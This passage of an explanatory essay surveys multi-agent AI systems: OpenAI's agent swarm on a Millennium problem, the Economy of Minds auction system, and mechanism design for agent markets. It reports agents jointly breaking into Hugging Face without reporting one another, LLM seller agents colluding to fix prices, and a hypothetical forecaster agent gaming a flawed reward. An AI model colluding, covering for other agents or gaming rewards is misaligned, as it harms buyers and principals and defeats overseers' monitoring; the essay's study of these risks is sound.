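With the possible blind spot, no number of agents can raise the chance of success above 60%. A small trial would not reveal this limit, because the two columns are almost the same up to 100 attempts. Tests with 16 agents are therefore weak evidence about whether the last 9,000 of 10,000 agents add anything.

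Some evidence suggests that copies think alike. Anthropic asked groups of agents to write short stories without suggesting a subject, and several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that choose the same title won't necessarily make the same mistakes, but the repetition makes it hard to believe that they think independently. Imas and colleagues also cite Hong and Page (2004), in which groups of varied problem solvers beat groups of the most able ones, who shared blind spots.

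OpenAI's instructions may have reduced this problem. Even if every copy had suspected that fluids always stay smooth, some groups would still have looked for a blow-up because OpenAI had told them to. Switching to a further-trained version of the model partway through may also have helped, if it had different blind spots.

### What sharing can add

Agents that share partial results can solve problems that agents working separately almost never would. Suppose a proof has three steps, and each agent has time for one try at each step, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. An agent working alone completes all three steps once in a billion attempts, so 10,000 separate agents have about a one-in-100,000 chance that any of them finishes the proof. If the agents can recognise a correct step and pass it on to everyone, their chance rises to about 99.99%.

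If the Navier–Stokes proof was like this, Brown's estimate understates how much working together helped. The agents did build on earlier results, most clearly the Euler solution. But OpenAI's staff gave them that solution, and could have given it to a single agent too. A single agent working for a year could also have built on its own partial results.

Anthropic's search for software flaws gives better evidence about sharing, because it had a comparison group. The 45 agents on a shared forum found about three times as many flaws per token as separate agents did, but most of that lead disappeared when the comparison was limited to the files that the separate agents had to search. Much of the forum's advantage may therefore have come from its agents' freedom to choose where to look, which Anthropic could also have given to the separate agents.

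The forum missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Agents built on the same model can therefore find different things when they have different instructions. If the two searches were independent, their overlap of 12 flaws would imply about 230 findable flaws in the files both covered, of which they found roughly 140 in total. The true number is probably higher, since some flaws are easier to find and both searches would tend to find those. The large number of flaws left to find may be why the forum was still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate when it stopped.

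The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the forum. The Opus 4.8 group had the same kind of forum but found less than a sixth as many flaws as the Mythos Preview group. The comparison is rough because the two groups may not have used equal numbers of tokens, but it is consistent with Brown's view that most of the credit belongs to the model.

### Who steered the agents

OpenAI's researchers chose the Millennium problems as the goal, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and decided when to combine the groups' insights. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents decided much of how to divide the work. They could not change what counted as a solution, because the Clay Institute had defined it in 2000 and Lean could check the proof, but few people who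 direct agents can specify what they want so exactly.

A proof checker such as Lean tests only whether a proof is valid, so it would accept one that an agent had stolen from a mathematician's computer. OpenAI therefore had to rely on other safeguards to supervise how the agents worked, and says it monitored and isolated them throughout. OpenAI's agents had also cooperated well in the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows why such safeguards matter. In 林's translation, Brown explains that none of the agents reported the others because training rewarded them for results, and reporting would have got in the way.

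## Economy of Minds, where agents bid for the right to act

OpenAI's 10,000 agents coordinated by sending one another messages. Economy of Minds, which researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere built in 2026, coordinates agents with money instead. Agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task, and the winner pays the agent that took the previous step. The system copies agents that make money and removes those that run out of it.

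### Baum's Hayek machine

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) proposed a learning system called the Hayek machine, in which many small computer programs traded control of a puzzle. The computer scientist John Holland had already designed a "bucket brigade", in which simple rules paid the rules that had acted before them. But Holland's system could create money out of nothing, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*.

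*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version of the machine. In each auction, every program works out which moves it would make and the value of the resulting position. It bids that value, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, makes its moves, and owns the puzzle until another program buys it. The program that owns the puzzle when it is solved collects the reward.

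One puzzle was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks one at a time. The programs started as random code and earned a reward only for a finished copy. When they had a built-in function that counted the correct blocks so far, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks. Competing methods solved stacks of eight blocks at most. Hundreds of programs took turns on a large stack. Some removed wrong blocks, most added correct ones, and a few specialised in declaring the copy finished.

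The machine also solved some puzzles from Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam. Baum and Durdanovic published the bids for one solution, which had a reward of 13.

| Program | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | +0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | +1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | +4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The last program won two auctions in a row, so it paid itself for the second, and the table omits that payment. It bid slightly too much on this puzzle but made money on others. The first three programs profited without solving anything because each left the puzzle in a state that another program would pay more for.

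This worked only under strict rules about money and ownership. When bugs let programs create money, the programs did so and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When Baum and Durdanovic made high bidders more likely to win instead of certain to win, the machine never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

Kwee and colleagues found a related version hard to reproduce. They began with five programs known to solve the block puzzle, and these programs soon built stacks of 30 blocks. Progress became much slower once the system could add new programs, probably because newcomers always won their first auction and disrupted a working team. When the system had to find its own programs, it got stuck at about five blocks. In Economy of Minds, newcomers also always win their first auction.

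### How the auction works

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced the small programs with agents built on a language model. All the agents in an economy use the same model, which never changes. They differ in their prompts and, on some tasks, in their tools. Each agent has a wake-up condition, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and a balance of money. A task then proceeds as follows:

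1. Every agent reads the current state of the task and decides whether its wake-up condition holds.
2. The highest bidder among the agents that are awake wins the right to act.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays "the house", an account that belongs to no agent.
4. The winner acts, and a new auction begins.
5. When the task ends, the last agent to act collects the reward.

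Suppose a searcher, a reader and a writer answer a question about a company's accounts. They bid 2, 3 and 4, and a correct answer earns 10.

| | Pays | Receives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2 to the house | 3 from the reader | +1 |
| Reader | 3 to the searcher | 4 from the writer | +1 |
| Writer | 4 to the reader | 10 as the reward | +6 |
| House | Nothing | 2 from the searcher | +2 |

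The searcher has the lowest bid, so it can act first only if the other two are asleep. The reader wakes when there is a document to read, and the writer wakes when there are figures to report. The wake-up conditions therefore set the order of the steps, and the bids determine which agent acts when several compete for the same step.

If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 4 and the other two still gain 1 each. But if the searcher keeps finding the wrong documents, the writer will eventually go bankrupt. The reader then has no buyer and loses 3 each time, and once the reader is bankrupt too, the searcher loses 2. A searcher that finds the right documents keeps its buyers in business. The *Economy of Minds* project page describes this as assigning credit with "no central judge", since nobody has to work out how much the search contributed to the answer. The drawback is that a bad searcher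 can bankrupt a good writer.

Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system removes any that have run out of money. It adds new agents in two ways. Exploitation copies a rich agent with small changes to its prompt. Exploration rewrites the prompt of a bankrupt or poor agent to correct its mistakes. The first time a new agent wakes up, the system sets its bid just above those of its competitors, so it is sure to get one chance to act. The bid then stays fixed.

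These newcomers push bids up. If a second writer enters at 4.1, it takes over the first writer's work, and the reader now receives 4.1. More writers can enter profitably until the bid is close to 10. By then a reader can afford to pay almost 10 as well, and the same thing happens to readers and then searchers. Qi and colleagues prove that, in the long run,

V − ε ≤ highest surviving bid ≤ V

where V is what the best available agent would receive on average for acting in that situation, and ε is the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its competitors. In the example, all three bids would end up just below 10. The agents would make almost no profit, and nearly the whole reward would go to the house.

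The proof assumes that the same situation recurs and that good newcomers keep arriving. The finance economy trained on only 30 tasks, so its bids were probably still far from these values.

### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues deliberately limited their agents. On competition mathematics, a planner, an executor and a verifier could each write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. On questions about company filings, each agent had only one of four tools. They compared these economies with "complete" agents, which had every tool and no such limits, and with other systems that improve through practice.

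| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | Complete agent: 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | Self-improving complete agents: 1.8% average, 5.0% best |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | – | Complete agent: 43.1 |
| Sending data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve, a code-evolving agent: 930 |

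The best mathematics run beat the complete agent by five points, but the average run was eight points behind it. The paper's ablation tests list 57.0 as the best run and 43.9 as the mean, although its main results give 57.0 with 3.36 in brackets, which looks like an average and its spread. The limited agents scored 15.9% before training, so the average run closed 78% of the gap between them and the complete agent. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that a typical economy beats a complete agent. With another model, Gemma 2 9B, the economy's score rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, less than a point above the complete agent's 44.3%.

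The finance test had only 20 questions, so each was worth five percentage points. The headline result of 60.0% means 12 correct answers, compared with nine for the complete agent and ten each for a debating group and a group of self-improving complete agents. The average of 52.5% in the ablation tests is only half a question above those two groups' scores.

The scientific test also had 20 questions, so its best score of 20% means four correct answers. Qi and colleagues took this score from several checkpoints, which are saved versions of the economy at different stages of training. Choosing the highest score after testing makes a lucky result more likely. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 8.5% and their results were independent, the best of ten would reach 20% about 58% of the time. Comparing average scores is fairer, and the economy still does better on average.

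In the chip design task, the agents looked for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network. The economy scored 39.3, where lower is better, compared with 80.2 for DOSA, a search method that doesn't use a language model. But a single agent with the same model reached 43.1, so about 90% of the improvement over DOSA did not require an economy. The agents did rediscover a way of arranging the calculations that engineers already knew to be effective, without being given it as a template. The model may have learned it from its training data.

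The economy had its clearest win on the cloud task, in which agents edited a program that chooses routes for sending data. The starting program's routes cost about $1,035. The economy lowered this to an average of $673 over three attempts, while OpenEvolve reached $930 with the same model. Choosing the best of many attempts by a group that did not evolve gave $999.

### Training, computation and the auction's share

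In some of these comparisons, the complete agents had less practice than the economies. The mathematics economy trained on 100 problems, while the complete agent's 51.9% is the model's officially reported score. In finance, the complete agent did not learn from the 30 training tasks. The self-improving groups and OpenEvolve are better comparisons because they also adapt.

Qi and colleagues also did not match the amount of computation. Every agent has to read the task before every step to decide whether to wake up, so 14 agents can make up to 140 decisions over ten steps, in addition to the ten actions. The cloud economy trained for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but one episode could include 22 actions, so these numbers don't show which used less computation. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, John (2026) reports that the researchers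 plan to compare, at equal budgets, a larger group, a single model that thinks for longer and a model with more training. The economies tested so far had 10 to 17 agents.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the finance economy to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
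| Without rewriting failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average score by less than one question in 20. Removing either way of improving the prompts lowered it much further, to below the economy's untrained score of 45.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts, with a small and uncertain contribution from the auction. The mathematics economy was not very sensitive to its financial settings. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average from 43.9% to 41.8%, and cutting the reward to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%.

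In a record of the science economy, descendants of one executor agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful training episodes. The original agent's prompt asked for clear working and correct units. Five generations later, the rewritten prompt also told the agent to count the equations against the unknowns and to substitute its result back into the original equations. An early problem about a superconducting circuit took ten steps and repeated checks by a verifier. A later problem about purifying proteins took three steps, because the executor now did much of the checking itself.

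This makes it harder to credit the group. If the improvement lies in one agent's prompt, a developer could give that prompt to a complete agent and run it alone. The most informative comparison would be with a single agent whose prompt had been rewritten as many times on the same problems.

The economy kept a mix of agents even after Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four finance tools. The generalist multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad warnings, such as to check every source, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise about their own tools. But the generalist had to win each step separately, so this doesn't show how well it would have done the whole task alone.

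### What the prices carry

Hayek argued that prices convey what people in different places know and adjust when circumstances change. The bids in Economy of Minds convey much less. An agent doesn't choose its bid, and when the newcomer rule sets it, the bid reflects what competitors bid rather than anything the agent knows about the task. Bids become informative only as agents that pay too much go bankrupt. If a website that the searcher depended on shut down, a human trader in its place would bid less the next day, but the searcher would keep bidding 2 until it ran out of money.

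An agent also bids the same amount on easy and hard problems. Programs in the Hayek machine (2000) estimated the value of each new position, so their bids could fall when a puzzle was going badly. Those bids therefore carried more information about the state of the problem than bids in Economy of Minds (2026) do. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and tying bids to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They connect this result to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

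During testing, no money changes hands. The bids only rank the agents, and the highest-ranked agent that is awake acts. The market is therefore a training method, and the finished system is closer to a priority list with conditions. Much of the information that coordinates the agents is in the task's shared record, which they read when deciding whether to wake up.

The knowledge in these experiments was not dispersed in Hayek's sense. All the agents shared one model, and the researchers created the divisions between them by limiting their tools and output. The researchers could remove those divisions, and did for the complete agents. The experiments are evidence that market rules can coordinate specialists, but they don't test whether a market can use knowledge that no planner could collect. Such a test would need agents with private information from different owners, who might also have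 reasons to bid dishonestly.

### Who sets the economy's goal

No agent in Economy of Minds assigns work to the others, but people decide what the work is for. Qi and colleagues chose the rewards, the rent, the starting roles and the rules for newcomers. On the cloud task, the reward was the fraction of the original cost that the agents saved, so a final cost of $657 earned a reward of about 0.365. Near the end of a cloud episode, the researchers allowed bids only from agents whose job was to submit the program. John reports that one of the researchers, Chloe Huangyuan Su, wants future agents to propose changes to the rules.

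Even a minor setting such as rent can change which agents survive. Suppose rent is 0.1 per task and a safety checker is needed once in every 100 tasks. The checker has to earn 10 on that one task to cover its rent, and 10 was the whole reward in the earlier example. Unless it starts with plenty of money, it may go bankrupt before it is needed. A designer who raised the rent to save computation could unintentionally remove the checker.

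A flawed reward would do more harm. Suppose the wholesaler orders that no shipment may arrive later than forecast, and implements this as a reward of 10 for each shipment that arrives by its forecast date. An honest forecaster gives the most likely date, earns the reward on 60% of shipments and bids 5, so its average profit is 1. Then a newcomer joins with a prompt to add a month to every date. It bids 5.1, wins whenever both are awake, and earns almost 5 per shipment. The honest forecaster never acts again and pays rent until it is bankrupt, while the system makes more copies of the newcomer. The agents that collect the port records still get paid, though the forecasts are now useless.

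These agents can mislead the wholesaler without intending to. The programs that exploited bugs in the Hayek machine didn't intend to mislead anyone either, but the whole system reorganised itself around the easiest source of money. Bankruptcy doesn't prevent this, because it removes agents that lose money, and the dishonest forecaster is the richest one. An agent that stopped the task to warn the wholesaler would lose its bid and earn nothing, unless the wholesaler had thought to pay for warnings.

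## Seller agents that fix prices and the limits of incentive design

Unlike the agents in Economy of Minds, which could not change their bids, the agents Anthropic tested in August 2026 set their own prices. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices.

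Each agent was working for itself, yet the group behaved like a cartel and buyers paid more as a result. Economists have a standard explanation for how this can happen without an agreement. They also have a theory of designing rules that lead self-interested participants to a better result, and they have proved several limits on what such rules can achieve.

### Why repeated competition keeps prices up

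In the Bertrand pricing game, sellers of identical goods set their prices at the same time, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose each unit costs the seller 10, and customers will buy 100 units a round at any price up to 14. If three sellers all charge 14, they share a profit of 400, or about 133 each. But a seller that charges 13.99 gets every customer and earns 399. Its rivals have the same reason to undercut it, so in a single round the price should fall to about 10.

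A price cut is less attractive if the sellers will meet again. Suppose they all charge 14 until somebody undercuts, and then charge 10 for ever. The seller that cuts gains about 266 once and loses 133 in every later round, so two later rounds wipe out the gain. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. With n sellers, keeping the price at 14 is worth

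(400/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 400/(n(1 − δ)),

while a cut is worth about 400. The high price therefore lasts if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. The sellers don't have to talk. They only have to see one another's prices, and the public board showed them.

The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody can punish a price cut in that round. It also shows that a high price can last, but so can many other prices. The theory does not predict which one a particular set of sellers will reach, so researchers have to run experiments.

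### What raises and lowers the agents' prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents set prices for slightly different products. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation. They quickly reached prices well above what theory predicts for a single round of competition. Prices were higher when the prompt told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability than when it reminded them that lower prices usually sell more. The first prompt also led to profits close to a monopolist's.

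The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned some runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with ones that warned of a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then charged substantially more. The main results also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

Collusion is weaker when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues ran a similar game with agents built on DeepSeek-R1 (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026). They told "patient" agents to consider long-term profit and short-sighted agents to consider only present profit.

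| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |

The rise from two sellers to three is surprising, but part of it may come from the benchmark, since the competitive price usually falls when another seller joins. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow, so a difference in ability did not help buyers.

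Having five sellers does not always protect buyers either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were still 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Anthropic's sellers had equal costs and could all see the same prices. Keppo and colleagues found their highest prices under similar conditions.

Prices also depend on how a company sets up its agent, and a regulator who read only the prompts would miss this. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where most conventional learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language model agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Prices fell towards cost when all the agents instead read a summary of their own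 profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds.

### A queue without a price

High prices harmed buyers in these experiments, but charging nothing can also cause problems. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents could make requests for free, and in the run with 2.4 million requests, they made about 20,500 for each accepted job.

Suppose ten agents each send 30 requests a second and the system accepts requests at random. Each agent gets 10% of the accepted jobs. If one agent cuts its rate to 15, its share falls to 5.3%. If all ten cut their rate to one request a second, each still gets 10%, and traffic falls to a thirtieth of what it was. No agent gains by slowing down alone, just as no seller in a price war gains by raising its price alone.

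Cooperation would have helped everyone who used the queue, but cooperation between sellers hurts their customers, so training agents to cooperate more is not a complete answer. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could let agents agree on good practice for a shared resource, but sellers could use one to fix prices.

A fee would also reduce the traffic. At a tenth of a cent per request, that run would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted job. The fee would work only if the agents treated spending their principals' money as a cost, and somebody would have to choose the amount. An auction can set a suitable price from the agents' own bids.

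### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design starts with the outcome a designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. He defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome. A mechanism is incentive compatible in the strongest sense if each participant does best by reporting the truth, whatever the others report.

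Suppose a computer has one free slot, worth 10 to agent A, 7 to agent B and 4 to agent C. If the winner pays its own bid, A will want to bid just over 7, but it has to guess what B will offer. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If each agent bids what the slot is worth to it, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If A bid 8 instead, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would lose the slot. B could win by bidding 11, but it would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so no agent can gain by lying about what the slot is worth to it.

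Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments extend this idea to more complicated choices. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays for the loss it causes the others:

payment = the others' best total without it − the others' total with it.

With one slot, A wins and pays 7, because the others would have got 7 without A and now get nothing. With two slots, A and B win. Without A, B and C would have got 11 between them, but with A they get only B's 7, so A pays 4. B also pays 4, because A and C would have got 14 without B and now get only A's 10.

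Under the revelation principle, any result that self-interested participants reach under complicated rules, such as several rounds of negotiation, can also be reached by asking them for the truth and giving them no reason to lie. Suppose every bidder in an auction does best by offering 70% of what the slot is worth to it. The designer can instead ask for true values and apply the 70% automatically, so that no bidder gains by lying. Proofs about truthful mechanisms therefore cover every form of bargaining, provided the participants choose their best strategies, which real agents may not do.

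### Collusion between bidders

Incentive compatibility protects an auction only from bidders who lie alone, so A and B can still both gain by lying together. If B stays out of the auction for the single slot, the price falls to C's bid of 4, and A can pay B for staying out.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Slot owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bids honestly | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| B stays out and A pays it 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

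The second-price rule makes this agreement easy to keep. Because the winner's price doesn't depend on its own bid, honest bidders don't have to guess what others will bid. For the same reason, A can still bid 10 under the agreement, so B can't profitably break its promise. If winners paid their own bids, A would have to bid just over 4 to benefit from the agreement, and B could then take the slot for 5.

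The owner can respond by setting a minimum price of 6, which limits the loss to 1. But the slot would stay empty if every agent valued it at less than 6.

### What no set of rules can do

The auctions rely on payments, and honesty is much harder to secure without them. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied rules that use participants' rankings to choose among at least three options, without payments or randomness. They proved that if participants may hold any ranking, any option can win, and nobody can gain by lying, the rule must make one participant a dictator, whose top choice always wins.

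Suppose nine agents vote on which port to use. Four prefer Antwerp, three Bremen and two Calais, so Antwerp wins. If the two Calais voters prefer Bremen to Antwerp, they do better by voting for Bremen, which then wins five to four. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. It doesn't apply to VCG payments either, because they assume that everyone values money in the same simple way.

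Bargaining between one buyer and one seller has a different limit, which *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize website's introduction to mechanism design, illustrates with the sale of a piano. The seller gains by overstating what the piano is worth to her, and the buyer by understating what it is worth to him, so they sometimes fail to trade even though both could gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can prevent this if taking part is voluntary, no outsider subsidizes the trade, and neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

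If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, then even under the best possible rules they trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. This limits what Krier's almost costless bargaining could achieve. Agents can make thousands of offers for a few cents, but each still has a reason to hide how much its principal would pay. The problem shrinks in a large market, where one trader's bid has little effect on the price.

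VCG payments also fail to balance the group's budget. Suppose A, B and C could share a data feed that costs 18 and is worth 10, 7 and 4 to them. They should buy it, because its total worth is 21. The Clarke–Groves version charges each agent the cost minus what the others say the feed is worth to them, so that no agent gains by misreporting its own value. A pays 18 − 11 = 7, B pays 18 − 14 = 4 and C pays 18 − 17 = 1. These payments total only 12, so somebody outside the group has to supply the other 6.

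In other cases such payments raise too much money. If the three agents owned the computer together and split the auction's price equally, B could raise its refund from 2.3 to 3.3 by bidding 9.9 instead of 7. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no mechanism can always choose the best option, make honesty the best strategy whatever others report, and exactly balance its budget. A designer can balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be the best strategy on average, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that some participants would then prefer not to take part.

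### Rewarding a team

Honest reports are not enough if agents also have to work. Bengt Holmström (1982) considered teams in which people can see the result but not how much each member contributed. If the members find the work burdensome and divide the whole reward among themselves, no way of dividing it gives everyone a reason to do the amount of work that is best for the team.

Suppose three agents with different owners write a report and split the fee equally. An extra hour of computation costs an agent's owner 4 and raises the fee by 9. The agent's share of the increase is only 3, so it skips the hour, though the team would gain a net 5. A larger share for one member means a smaller share for another. Since nobody can see whose work raised the fee, all three would have to receive the full 9, which means paying out 27 when the fee rose by only 9. The café managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's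 model have the same problem when they keep only a third of the value they help to create.

Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who doesn't have to pay out everything the team earns. For example, the outsider can pay the team well if the report meets a target that requires everyone's effort, and pay nothing if it falls short. But whoever keeps the unpaid money gains when the team fails.

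Designers of agent systems can easily miss this problem because they use "incentive compatible" to mean different things. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes that agents from different organisations form temporary teams and divide the whole reward. It calls a team incentive compatible if no member would do better by leaving. A team can meet that condition even if one member secretly does only half its work.

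### One owner with many names

The theory usually assumes that each bidder is a separate participant. This assumption is poor for agents because an owner can copy an agent and register the copies under different names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that creating another identity online costs next to nothing.

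An agent can defeat VCG payments by bidding under false names. Suppose two slots are for sale, and agents D and E each need both. The pair is worth 10 to D and 8 to E, so D should win and pay 8. But if E enters as two agents, E1 and E2, which each bid 10 for a single slot, their bids total 20 and they win. Without E1, the best total for the others would be 10, and with E1 it is still 10, because E2 gets a slot. E1 therefore pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does E2, so E gets both slots for free even though D values them more.

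In a second-price auction for one slot, bidding under extra names doesn't help a buyer, because another bid can only raise the price. But the seller could enter a false bid of 9.9 and make A pay that instead of 7. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) studies auctions in which buyers invite other buyers, and finds that few existing designs resist false names. It also gives a mechanism that is incentive compatible in the usual sense but still vulnerable to them.

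Research on false names is older than language model agents, and *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of them in auctions, voting and file sharing. But agents make it easier to give each false name a history and a convincing way of negotiating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of some 88 agents each. Many of those people may have had honest reasons for running several agents, but the number of agents would still be a badly misleading measure of public opinion or competition. If eight seller agents have the same owner, they don't need to collude, because the owner can set one price for all of them.

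### Identity and reputation

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for what it does. An auction could then treat E1 and E2 as a single bidder. But the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can't foresee much of what it will do. Another possibility is to make agents legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize. Neither approach would stop A and B from colluding, because they have different owners.

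Lasting records would give agents the reputation they lack, as long as their owners could not erase the records or start over under new names. But public records can help a cartel, because they show which seller cut its price. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, restricting one seller's access to its rival's past prices reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. Buyers need to compare prices, so a marketplace can't easily hide them from sellers. Records of whether agents deliver what they promise are less likely to help a cartel.

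### Penalties

Penalties can work even when agents don't know the rule behind them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that a regulator was watching the market. The second reduced a seller's profit according to how much and how long it had overcharged, without telling the agents why. The third added a seller that chose random prices around the competitive level. The table shows results for the prompt that had produced the higher prices. On its index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

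| Remedy | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 |

Each remedy had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Garra could also calculate the competitive price from the formula for demand, whereas a real regulator would have to estimate it and might punish sellers whose costs had risen.

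*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also found that enforced penalties worked better than instructions, in a market where pairs of agents could divide the products between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% when the system enforced published penalties. A ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. With 90 runs for each condition, this is stronger evidence than Garra's that instructions alone are not enough.

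### Agents with trained preferences

The theorems take participants' preferences as given, which makes sense for people. But a developer can choose some of an agent's preferences, which can remove a problem that no payment rule could solve. Holmström's team members shirk because effort is a burden and they keep only part of the reward. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can design agents to have no incentive to shirk. Similarly, two agents trained to report their principals' true values would complete every worthwhile trade.

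But a principal may not want such an agent. If the seller's agent admits that the piano is worth only $20 to her, and the buyer's agent claims it is worth $25 to him, the seller will get a low price. Each principal therefore has a reason to choose a tougher or less honest agent. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom in which the agents destroy much of the value they are bargaining over. Similarly, a shop gains from an agent that keeps prices high, and a company that supplies agents to many shops could profit by selling agents that collude well.

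Honest agents are therefore easiest to maintain where one owner controls them all. Where owners compete, a law or the AI providers would have to impose honesty on everyone, and somebody would have to check that the training had worked. Agents can also depart from their training by cooperating too little. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated game could talk to each other and would have earned more by cooperating, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once.

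### What a designer can guarantee

A designer can guarantee that honesty is each bidder's best choice if the bidders have separate owners, act alone, know what they want and value money as the rules assume. But the designer can't also guarantee all three of the best outcome, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case, and has to decide which to give up. A company that runs all the agents itself can give up voluntary participation and a balanced budget with little loss, because its agents can't refuse to take part and a deficit in their internal accounts doesn't lose the company any money.

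*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) proposes such a system. A planner calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would improve the overall result, and pays the agent accordingly. Each agent weighs the payment against its own costs, which the planner doesn't need to know. Under the paper's assumptions, the agents' self-interested choices lead to the best overall result. But the planner must be able to write its goal as a smooth formula with a single best point, and the total it pays out may not match what it takes in. If the planner knew every agent's costs and could give the agents orders, the payments would add no useful information. The approach is most useful when one organisation sets the goal but its agents know things it does not.

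In an open market, independent owners can leave, hide information and make side deals, so outcomes are much less certain. A designer can still reduce harm by limiting what sellers see of one another's prices, making it easy for new sellers to enter and enforcing penalties, but none of these measures guarantees competitive prices.

Every mechanism also serves a goal that somebody chose. Grassi leaves open whether the planner's goal reflects human values, and *Popular information* predicts that the people who choose an institution will choose one that suits their own interests. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may have little reason to stop its sellers from keeping prices high.

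## Three agents with conflicting orders and whether a group's goal can be specified

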